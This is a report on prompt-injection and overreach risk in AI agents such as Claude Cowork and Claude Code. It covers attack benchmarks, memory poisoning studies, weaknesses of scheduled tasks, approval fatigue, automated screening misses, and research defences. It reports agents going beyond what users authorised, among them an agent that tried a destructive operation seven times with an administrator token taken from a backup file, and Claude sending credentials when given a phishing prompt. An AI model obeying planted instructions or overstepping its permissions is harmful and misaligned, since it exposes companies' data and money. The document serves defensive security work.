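For Opus 4.7, rounding could explain the whole difference. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which over 100 independent attempts would give 4.9% to 13.9%. Rounding can't explain the gap between 99% and 63% for Opus 4.5.

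A more likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the screen test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked, while all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 failed. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

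The attempts also depend on one another. If an attacker sends 100 versions of the same idea and the model detects that idea, all 100 will probably fail. Attackers who learn from their failures push the measured success rate back up.

An average can therefore hide a serious weakness. A company whose agent does the kind of work in the one vulnerable scenario faces a risk many times the published rate, and a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. Most other companies would face a lower risk than the average.

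### Why a benchmark rate is not a company's incident rate

Every attempt in a benchmark is an attack, so the results don't show how often a company's agents will encounter one. Most documents in a company are harmless, and nobody knows how many are not. Suppose a company's agents read 200,000 outside documents a year and follow 0.2% of the planted instructions they encounter, a rate taken from a benchmark. If ten of the documents are hostile, the company should expect one successful attack in 50 years. If 1,000 are hostile, it should expect two a year.

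Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance of discovery. But attackers don't need to target anyone in particular, because an instruction planted on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. If 500 employees' agents read the page and each has an independent 0.2% chance of following the instruction, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The agents probably run the same model with the same settings, however, so it is more realistic to expect that either nearly all of them will resist or many will comply together. Agents that run on a schedule increase exposure because they may read the same sources every day.

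An agent's access limits the harm a successful injection can cause. The same planted sentence might make an agent that can only read newsletters write a misleading summary, and make one that can pay suppliers send a fraudulent payment. Benchmark scenarios use their own tools and data, which won't match the company's.

These figures are more useful for comparing models. If two models take the same test and one fails ten times as often, a company has good reason to prefer the other, though it should still check the result on its own kind of work.

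### Will better models make the risk tolerable?

Optimists can point to rapid improvement. After 100 attempts on Gray Swan benchmarks, attackers had succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 5% to 6% of the time against Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the absence of successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios "a big deal". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that with layered defences the success rate "drops to ~0". Companies already tolerate some phishing and invoice fraud, and on this view prompt injection could become a similarly small risk.

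Sceptics doubt that the remaining cases will disappear. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Despite its good results, Anthropic says that defences in the model can never be 100% effective and can't be the only protection.

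Schneier's claim predates all the models in the current tests, and the improvement since then is too large to dismiss, but it has not been steady. In the browser test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, so a company can't assume that its next model will be harder to manipulate. Attackers also have no reason to spread their efforts evenly over 14 scenarios once they find one that works.

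The two sides disagree mostly about how a reviewer may use a low rate. For an agent that summarises newsletters and can't send or change anything, a rate of 0.2% is probably good enough by itself, because the worst result is a bad summary. If an agent can send the salary file to a stranger, the same rate isn't enough, because a single successful injection could cause a loss the company can't reverse. The reviewer should then assume that an injection will eventually succeed and ask what else would prevent the loss. A better model still reduces how often the other controls are needed.

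PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) advises companies to restrict what the agent can read, who can add to those sources, what the agent can do and where its output can go. Its strictest configuration removes connectors and plugins and cuts off network access for the code the agent runs. It still allows web search and local files, so hostile text can reach the model. Such limits also need testing, because the Claude in Chrome setting for blocking chosen websites did not appear to work when PromptArmor tried it.

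## Tasks that run on a schedule without supervision

A scheduled task, which an agent repeats at set times, usually runs with nobody watching. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user was present when Cowork uploaded her loan estimate and could have noticed an odd command. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork on 25 February 2026. On 7 July, it began letting them run while all of the employee's devices are offline, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

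### The life of a scheduled task

Suppose the accounts clerk wants a list of new supplier invoices at 7 a.m. every weekday. She describes the job, Claude proposes a name, a schedule and a set of instructions, and she clicks "Schedule". According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, Claude saves the instructions and starts a new Cowork session with them each time the task runs. The clerk can also fill in a form, where she chooses the approval mode and, if she likes, a model and a folder.

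Each run can use the connectors, skills and plugins she has set up in Cowork. The invoice task needs only her mailbox and the purchase orders, but if she has also connected the customer database, the task can probably reach that too.

A scheduled task normally runs on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment that disappears when the run ends. If the user picks a folder on their computer, the task runs only while the computer is awake and the Claude app is open. Companies should check where older tasks run now. Anthropic previously said that on its plans for individuals, tasks created on a computer before 6 October would stay there. It now says such tasks move to the cloud automatically, including on business plans where cloud sessions are turned on.

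Every morning, a clerk's scheduled task reads whatever has arrived since the day before, much of it from outside the company. She can open the result and past runs on her "Scheduled" page. If the agent sends a message from her account at 7 a.m., it looks like she sent it, and Anthropic holds her responsible for what her scheduled tasks do.

Claude Code has a similar feature, and its tasks can also start in response to events such as a proposed change to a code repository. If the repository is public, an outsider may be able to decide when the agent runs and what it reads. Another program can also start a task and send text with the request. Anthropic labels this text as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the task's saved instructions say to.

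### What changes when nobody is there

An employee who watches an agent work can stop it halfway through a mistake. During a scheduled run, there may be nobody to answer a request for approval. If the employee has set the email tool to "Always ask", the run may wait for an answer or finish without sending anything. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes an option that avoids this, "Allow for all scheduled runs". The employee chooses it once, perhaps after looking at one harmless message, and it also covers messages that the agent will write months later.

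She could instead have an automated check review the agent's actions, or turn approvals off altogether. With either option, nobody watches the task run, although Cowork still requires her approval before it permanently deletes a file.

The status of a finished run can also be misleading. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure. The agent may have been unable to do the work, or may have done more than it was asked to, and someone has to open the run to find out.

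A schedule also repeats the agent's exposure to hostile content. If someone leaves a hostile document in a shared folder, an agent that checks the folder once a year at an employee's request will probably never read it, but one scheduled to read the folder every morning will read it the next day and on each later run until someone removes it.

Access also continues between runs. Anthropic deletes the temporary environment, but the clerk's mailbox stays connected. Claude Code includes all of a user's connectors in a new task unless the user removes them, so a task that sorts bug reports may also be able to post in Slack.

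This standing access can grow without anyone editing the task. On 7 July, Anthropic added tools for sending email and changing files to its Microsoft 365 connector. Administrators have to enable them. Suppose the clerk wrote a task in June to summarise her mail, and her company turned on the new tools in August. The unchanged task would then run with a connector that could send mail, subject to her approval settings. A reviewer who approved the task in June would have to review it again.

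### What one manipulation can leave behind

A manipulated run does the most damage when it changes what later runs read. Deleting the temporary environment removes any hostile program left there, but not changes to the task's saved instructions, the agent's memory or the files it works with.

A scheduled task's saved instructions carry the most authority. In Claude Code, the agent treats them as its assignment and a web page it fetches as outside content. The instructions can't count as approval for an action during the run, which limits what an attacker could gain by changing them. In Cowork's newer interface, a person has to click "Schedule" to create a proposed task, but she may approve a long set of instructions without noticing a sentence that came from a document.

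Since 25 August, Claude has shared memory between chat and Cowork's cloud sessions, so a manipulative note planted in memory during a chat can carry over into a scheduled run. The clerk can read and delete these notes in her settings, but she may not think to look. Anthropic reported in September that memory was off by default for business plans. A company that turns it on should include scheduled tasks in the review.

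Files are easier to overlook. When a Cowork session works in a folder on the employee's computer, Claude can update the folder's standing instructions by itself, and later sessions there follow them. Projects, which group related tasks, also have their own instructions. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for security teams, warns that administrators can't see project instructions in their console. Even an ordinary output can carry a manipulation into later runs. If the invoice task reads last week's list to avoid repeating entries, a false bank account in that list may reappear in this week's.

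*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on the memory of three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered factual questions and one that handled health records. The researchers planted hostile records in the agents' stored knowledge. These records took effect only when a later request contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than one record in 1,000 was hostile. The agents' ordinary performance fell by less than 1%, so a company that tested only routine requests would probably have missed the attack.

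Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker without that access, an ordinary user who sent requests to an agent that stored them and reused them for other people. More than 95% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records produced the intended wrong result in more than 70% of later tests.

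These rates probably overstate the risk to an agent like the clerk's. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the second kind of attack on agents that handled health records, and found it much less effective when the memory already held many legitimate records. It also found that a defensive filter strict enough to stop hostile entries could reject legitimate ones. All three studies used research agents, often with models that companies have since replaced. Cowork's memory also belongs to one account, so an outsider would have to reach it through something the clerk's agent reads. The studies are better evidence that a few planted records can matter than of how often this will happen in an office.

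### 250 runs in a year

The following example is an upper-end illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the invoice task runs on 250 working days and meets hostile content every time. Suppose also that each run has an independent 0.1% chance of following it, roughly the single-attempt rate reported for Opus 4.7. The chance of at least one manipulation during the year is

1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%.

Actual exposure should be much rarer because only genuine invoices arrive on most mornings. If hostile content arrived on five days instead of 250, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

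The runs are not independent. If the same hostile document sits in the folder all year, the same model reads it every morning with the same instructions and will probably respond in the same way. In the extreme case, where every run has the same outcome, there is a 0.1% chance that all 250 runs in the year are manipulated and a 99.9% chance that none are. The average is still 0.25 manipulated runs a year, the same as if the runs were independent.

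The runs become less alike when the inputs or the model change during the year. An attacker who controls a web page can rewrite it every night, and a new model may respond differently to a document that the old one ignored for months.

Persistence has a much larger effect on the average. Suppose the runs are independent again, but the first successful manipulation changes a stored file and so affects every later run until the end of the year. The chance that run k is affected is then 1 − 0.999^k. Summing this over 250 runs gives an average of about 29 affected runs, more than 100 times as many as before. If someone finds and removes the manipulation at the end of each five-day week, the average falls to about 0.75.

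| Assumption, with hostile content on every run | Chance of any manipulation in the year | Average number of affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, nothing persists | 22% | 0.25 |
| The same outcome on every run | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Independent runs, effect lasts until the end of the year | 22% | 29 |
| Independent runs, a weekly check removes the effect | 22% | 0.75 |

The weekly check doesn't prevent the first manipulation, so it helps little if one bad run can send the supplier list to a stranger. It helps a great deal when the harm builds up slowly, such as when a wrong bank account reappears in every list.

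### Anthropic's advice and the reason companies automate

Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk tasks, such as summaries, and not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or do other things that are hard to undo. It also advises them to check the results after each run, and to pause or delete tasks they no longer need. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's staff and students much the same warning.

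Pausing unused tasks takes almost no effort, and it ends both the repeated exposure and the standing access. The rest of the advice is harder to reconcile with people's reasons for scheduling work. In *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork* (2026), Keema called a similar feature in Microsoft's agent indispensable and supposed that most people want AI to automate their work. Anthropic promotes the feature in similar terms. Its *Delegating and scheduling tasks in Claude Cowork* shows users how to prepare for a major call from their calendar, Slack, email and past meeting notes, and how to set up recurring tasks that run while they do other things. For many employees, those sources contain the most sensitive material they have.

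The safety of a summary task also depends on which tools it can use. A daily briefing on a mailbox reads private data and text from strangers, which are two parts of Willison's trifecta. If the task can also send email or fetch any web address, the trifecta is complete, even though the user asked only for a summary. To follow the advice properly, a company needs to remove those tools from the task's reach as well as choose a harmless-sounding job.

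Checking each run also takes time. Suppose the invoice list saves the clerk 15 minutes every morning. She can read it in two minutes, but she can't tell from it whether the agent also forwarded an invoice to someone. To find out, she has to open the run and look at the tools it used, which might take ten minutes and use up most of the time she saved. She will probably do this carefully for a week and then stop.

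For most office work, it is better to schedule the preparation and leave the consequential step to a person. The task could match invoices with orders and draft the payments at 7 a.m., and a clerk could release them at 9. She still avoids most of the work and has to check only the payments. This works only if the payment system blocks each payment until she releases it.

Some tasks are harder to divide. A company may want an agent to answer customers overnight so that they don't have to wait until morning. This goes against Anthropic's advice, however carefully the company sets it up. The company then has to decide whether it could accept the worst message the agent might send going to every customer who writes that night.

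### Which switches administrators have

Until recently, companies had little central control over scheduled tasks. Harmonic Security reported in the September 2026 version of its guide that administrators had no dedicated switch for these tasks, and that there was no approval process and no documented limit on their number. It recommended allowing only read-only tasks and keeping a reviewed inventory of them.

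Anthropic's current documentation lists a dedicated switch for scheduled tasks, labelled "Scheduled tasks (Was Routines)" because the feature was previously called Routines in Claude Code. When an owner turns it off for the whole organisation, existing Claude Code tasks stop running and employees can't create new ones. On Enterprise plans, administrators can also set it for each role, and Anthropic says that turning it off for a role also turns off Cowork's scheduled tasks in the cloud. The organisation-wide switch should do the same, because no role can grant a feature that the organisation has disabled.

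Administrators could easily miss the switch because it is among the settings for remote sessions, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes the controls for Cowork without mentioning it.

| Control | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tasks, whole organisation | Stops existing tasks and prevents new ones | Affects Claude Code as well as Cowork |
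| Scheduled tasks, by role (Enterprise) | Limits the feature to chosen groups | An employee keeps the feature if any of her roles grants it |
| Run Cowork in the cloud | Decides whether Cowork may run on Anthropic's servers | On by default for Team plans, off for Enterprise |
| Computer access, by role (Enterprise) | Decides whether scheduled tasks can reach files, apps and the browser on the employee's computer | Doesn't affect sessions that she runs from the desktop app on that computer |

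Anthropic's description of the role switch mentions only Cowork tasks in the cloud, so a company that keeps Cowork on employees' own computers should test whether the switch also stops tasks there. If scheduled tasks were already on for the organisation, existing roles that include Cowork have the permission unless someone removes it. A company that wants to limit scheduled tasks to a pilot group therefore has to remove the permission from its other roles.

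None of these switches distinguishes a weekly summary from a task that emails customers, so administrators have to use the connector settings to block the email tool for people whose tasks don't need it.

### Finding tasks and noticing new ones

A company that allows scheduled tasks needs to know which ones exist. Langdock, which sells an AI platform to companies, handles this more simply than Cowork. It gives administrators one table of every scheduled task in the workspace, where they can see each task's owner, frequency, status, last run and number of runs in the past 30 days, and turn any task off. A reviewer could use the table to quickly find an hourly task that is still running after its owner changed jobs.

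In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, an administrator can open a list of scheduled work and see who set up each item. Anthropic says there is no log of every action and who asked for it. In Cowork, the documented list shows employees the tasks they created, so a security team may have to ask employees for their lists or build an inventory from records of past sessions.

An alert when someone creates a task would be even more useful, because the team could review the task before its first run. Companies can stream Cowork's activity to their own monitoring software, but Harmonic Security's list of the streamed events includes none for the creation of a scheduled task. The listed events are prompts, responses, tool results, approval decisions, model requests, and errors from those requests.

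Enterprise customers have another possible source in Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets their software retrieve records of what employees do in Claude. It includes an activity feed that they can filter by type and by person. The feed covers a wide range of events, including the creation of a Claude Code agent. A security team can find out whether it also covers scheduled tasks by creating a harmless one and watching for a new entry. The team should turn the feed on before employees start using Cowork, because it doesn't include anything that happened before it was turned on.

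If no entry appears, the team can search session records for instructions that repeat at the same time each day. This would find a task only after several runs, too late to prevent a leak on the first morning but soon enough to keep a false bank account from appearing in a year of lists.

In a large company, alerts on every new task would soon make the important ones hard to find. If 500 employees each create three tasks in the first month, the security team will receive 1,500 alerts, most of them about calendars and news. The team could start with tasks whose owners have connectors that can send, pay or delete, and ask each owner what the task is for and when it should end.

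## Approval prompts and technical limits on an agent

A company can ask a person to approve each risky action an agent proposes, have software screen the actions, or make some of them technically impossible. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed a person's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

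Anthropic's usage records showed that people approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. These figures are not error rates, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

Anthropic's article also reports an experiment on how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

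The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. Approval fatigue, rather than the low stakes, explains why they got worse as the session went on, because people give less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in which the agent could read files and write in its project folder, but had no network access by default. Commands inside the sandbox mostly ran without a prompt, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether the agent became safer. The experiment suggests that developers would read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic didn't measure whether they do.

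### Developers and office workers

An approval prompt protects only users who understand what they are approving. Most developers can read a command and see what it would delete, but an accounts clerk asked to approve code that clears temporary files can't tell whether it would also delete her invoices. Anthropic concludes that when approval requires expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a boundary that is always on. This is why Cowork runs code in a virtual machine.

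For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure what data the agent used or what it did out of view. How closely they checked the agent also depended on trust and time pressure. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. An "always allow" button can turn a tired user's click into a standing permission.

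Office workers may handle approval prompts better when the prompts describe the consequence of an action in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

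The group with standing rules had the weakest protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then often approved the action when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that wants to rule out an action has to block it centrally.

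### Automatic screening

In auto mode, a second AI model takes over most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing the project don't require this check. For other actions, the screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

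Anthropic measured two kinds of error on different sets of actions:

- The screening missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The test used 52 real cases from Anthropic's own staff, so the screening let through about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.
- It blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions, or roughly 40 of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees.

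If an agent attempted 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones, screening at these rates would block about 40 of the harmless ones and eight of the overeager ones. Most blocks would be false alarms, and two overeager actions would still go through. A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

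In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user may ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the screening model treats this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The screening still did far better than the 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers caught just six commands that the screening missed. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. In Cowork, most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's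 guide for administrators.

An outside test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks whose limits the user had left unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the benchmark counted other people's files as off limits. The screening approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

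Better judgement could not have prevented most of these errors, because for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule against the action was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions for screening.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the rules stated |
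|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rate for the original requests rose from 54% to 67% between the two rounds although the actions were identical, so the same screening can produce a different result on another day. Even with the rules stated, Codex approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it assessed the possible damage as small.

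The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The added rules were also complete and correct, which a company's own rules may not be. But stating whose files an agent may delete takes only one sentence, and it helped where stronger screening models did not.

### When the request comes from the agent's own user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing email. It looked like a colleague's request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. An employee ran the prompt, and when the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

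The 25 runs used a single prompt, so they don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. But they exposed a gap in the model's defences, which rely on detecting actions that conflict with what the user wants. The user had supplied the instruction herself, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too.

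Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should refuse even when the user asks for them, including sending secrets outside the company. This would help in such a case, but it relies on a model to recognise the action. A network block on the outside address would have stopped the transfer even if the model had failed to recognise it, and a folder limit would have prevented the agent from reading the credentials.

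### What each technical limit stops

Isolated execution separates the code an agent runs from the rest of the computer. Cowork's virtual machine has its own files and processes, so a harmful program inside it can't read the user's documents elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code's sandbox is easier to escape because a process outside it decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

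Isolation doesn't cover the shared folder, connected accounts or local MCP servers. It also kept companies' own security software, at first, from seeing what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Companies can now run their monitoring software inside the virtual machine for sessions on employees' computers, but this feature is still in beta.

Restricted folders limit which files the agent can access. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents the agent from deleting invoices, for example, but it could still overwrite them with wrong figures. Read-only access prevents both, although the agent can still read the invoices and send their contents elsewhere.

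Egress control restricts what an agent can send out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs both folder and network limits. A manipulated agent could send out any sensitive file it can read if it has no network limit, and without a folder limit it could escape the sandbox by changing files and regain network access.

Even with egress control, an agent can still send data to permitted destinations, as the Cowork file case showed. In Cowork, web search, web fetch and MCP connections, including Claude in Chrome, also bypass the control, so administrators have to turn off web search and Claude in Chrome separately. If they tighten the network settings during an incident, sessions that are already open keep the old settings.

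Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment prevents the agent from leaking them. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, for example, it never holds the user's real GitHub credential. It gives a limited substitute to a separate program called a proxy. The proxy checks the request, including whether the agent is sending code to the right branch, and only then adds the real credential. An attacker who took over the agent couldn't steal the real credential and use it elsewhere, but the proxy would still let them send harmful code to the permitted branch.

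Short-lived credentials give an attacker less time to misuse them. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token that lasts one session and can be revoked without disturbing the employee's own access. A company can go further and issue only the credentials needed for a single task, so that even a highly capable agent has no others to misuse. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that single-task credentials are more practical for agents than they were for people, because an agent's task arrives as text, and software can work out the necessary permissions from it.

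The weak point is working out what access the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more access than the user intended. Expiry also can't undo what the agent has already done. If the invoice agent reads the supplier list during a ten-minute permission, the list stays in its context after the permission ends.

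Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to account for this. An agent would start with little access and pay for more out of a limited budget, with the price rising as it nears a forbidden combination. The multiplier is

s = 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has already acquired. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the forbidden combination has three properties. Having one gives a multiplier of 1.5 and having two gives 3, while the system refuses the third at any price. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent has given up the access. The researchers haven't tested the proposal, and it isn't clear that an agent would save its budget for when it needs it.

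Finally, the system that an action would affect can enforce its own rules. For example, a payment system can reject new bank details that lack a second signature, whether they come from the clerk, her agent or an attacker. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules for coding agents with a technical gate of this kind. One agent tried a destructive operation on a calendar system seven times, using several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked every attempt. It had to intervene in only five of 90 steps, but a valid administrator's token would have passed a control that checked only credentials.

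A rule about which actions are allowed can still let through a permitted action with the wrong details. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested false claims planted in material that an agent needs for its job. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a marketplace dispute cites an invented policy to raise a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. A rule about tools would not block this, because the agent is supposed to issue a refund. Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a policy on tool use. The marketplace could stop the inflated refund by having its payment system compare the amount with the order record.

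### Research on least privilege for agents

Researchers have tried to build least privilege into the software around the model. They report how much this reduces the work an agent completes, a figure vendors seldom publish.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a framework called SEAGENT. It uses mandatory access control, which enforces central rules whatever the agent decides. Administrators label each tool and data source by how sensitive it is and how much they trust it. SEAGENT then tracks how information moves between them and blocks forbidden routes. For instance, it could stop an agent that has just read an outside email from opening a smart lock.

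On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. In most tests, SEAGENT interfered little with ordinary work. With its memory feature turned on, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The largest drop was on tasks with two tools, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

These results depend on correct labels, which people had checked by hand. SEAGENT raised only two false alarms in one set of tests, both because the agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let a planted instruction through, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. The researchers also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them, so the results are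 little evidence of how well SEAGENT handles an agent's own mistakes.

In June, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, took a different approach and hid tools until the agent needed them. An agent that is summarising an email has no use for a "send" tool, and an instruction hidden in the email can't trigger a tool that isn't there. Their method looks for a series of tool calls that would complete the task and picks the one with the lowest score:

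score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The setting λ determines how strongly the method avoids dangerous tools. A risky tool on the chosen route stays hidden until a trusted step authorises it, for example by confirming the recipient of an email.

The researchers built an artificial benchmark with 100 tools and 182 tasks, and a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could. When the agent could see all the tools, every attack triggered a high-risk call. When it saw only the tools its next step required, with no check on risk, 25% of attacks succeeded in triggering one. With the full method, no attack did, and the agent still completed every task. Tests with seven real models gave the same result. But with λ set to 0.5 instead of 2, the method chose short routes through dangerous tools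 and then withheld those tools, so task completion fell to 89%.

The protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. Authorisation is rather easy to get in the benchmark, where reading an email can count as approval to delete it. A company would want a person or a separate system to give that approval. The method also can't stop an agent from using an authorised tool badly, for example by paying a supplier the wrong amount.

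### Separating instructions from data

A more ambitious design keeps the model that makes decisions from seeing untrusted text. In CaMeL, the best-known version, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the emails and documents but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an invoice can distort what the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

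In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on teams of agents that delegate work to one another. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

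The benefit differs widely between the models in the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these figures, a company with a current model would give up 13 points of completed work for almost no reduction in successful attacks. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and CaMeL's main attraction is that it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

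That protection doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated it as a request from its user. After the researchers sent such text through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points.

Other tests disagree about how well these designs work:

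- *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which enforces rules on tools and their inputs, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks.
- In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, with 27.5% of the work completed. A filter that looks for planted instructions let 7.5% of attacks through but kept completion at 90%.
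- *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line and found no clear gain in security from either. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models.

Some of the lost work is inherent in CaMeL's design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL can't handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data. Answering a tender, for example, means following an outsider's instructions, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

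### Would tight limits drive employees to other tools?

Critics of tight limits argue that if the approved agent can't do the job, employees under pressure may use a personal account or another AI service that the company doesn't monitor. The company's total exposure could then grow even though the approved agent's blast radius had shrunk.

The closest published evidence is about people who turned off the checks in a tool they already had. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Some employees might plausibly switch tools too, but this evidence doesn't measure that, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that prompts backfire. The evidence also counts more against constant prompts than against technical limits.

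Technical limits can replace approval prompts. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made isolated environment in which Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action. This approach requires maintenance, because somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A company that doesn't plan for this will probably end up with the frustrated employees the critics describe.

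Clear limits can also make an agent more useful. When Yang and colleagues had the three coding agents redo their tasks with the permitted scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, since the added rules helped define the correct result. But an employee who asks for a clean-up also has a correct result in mind, and the agent can't reliably reach it without knowing whose files to leave alone.

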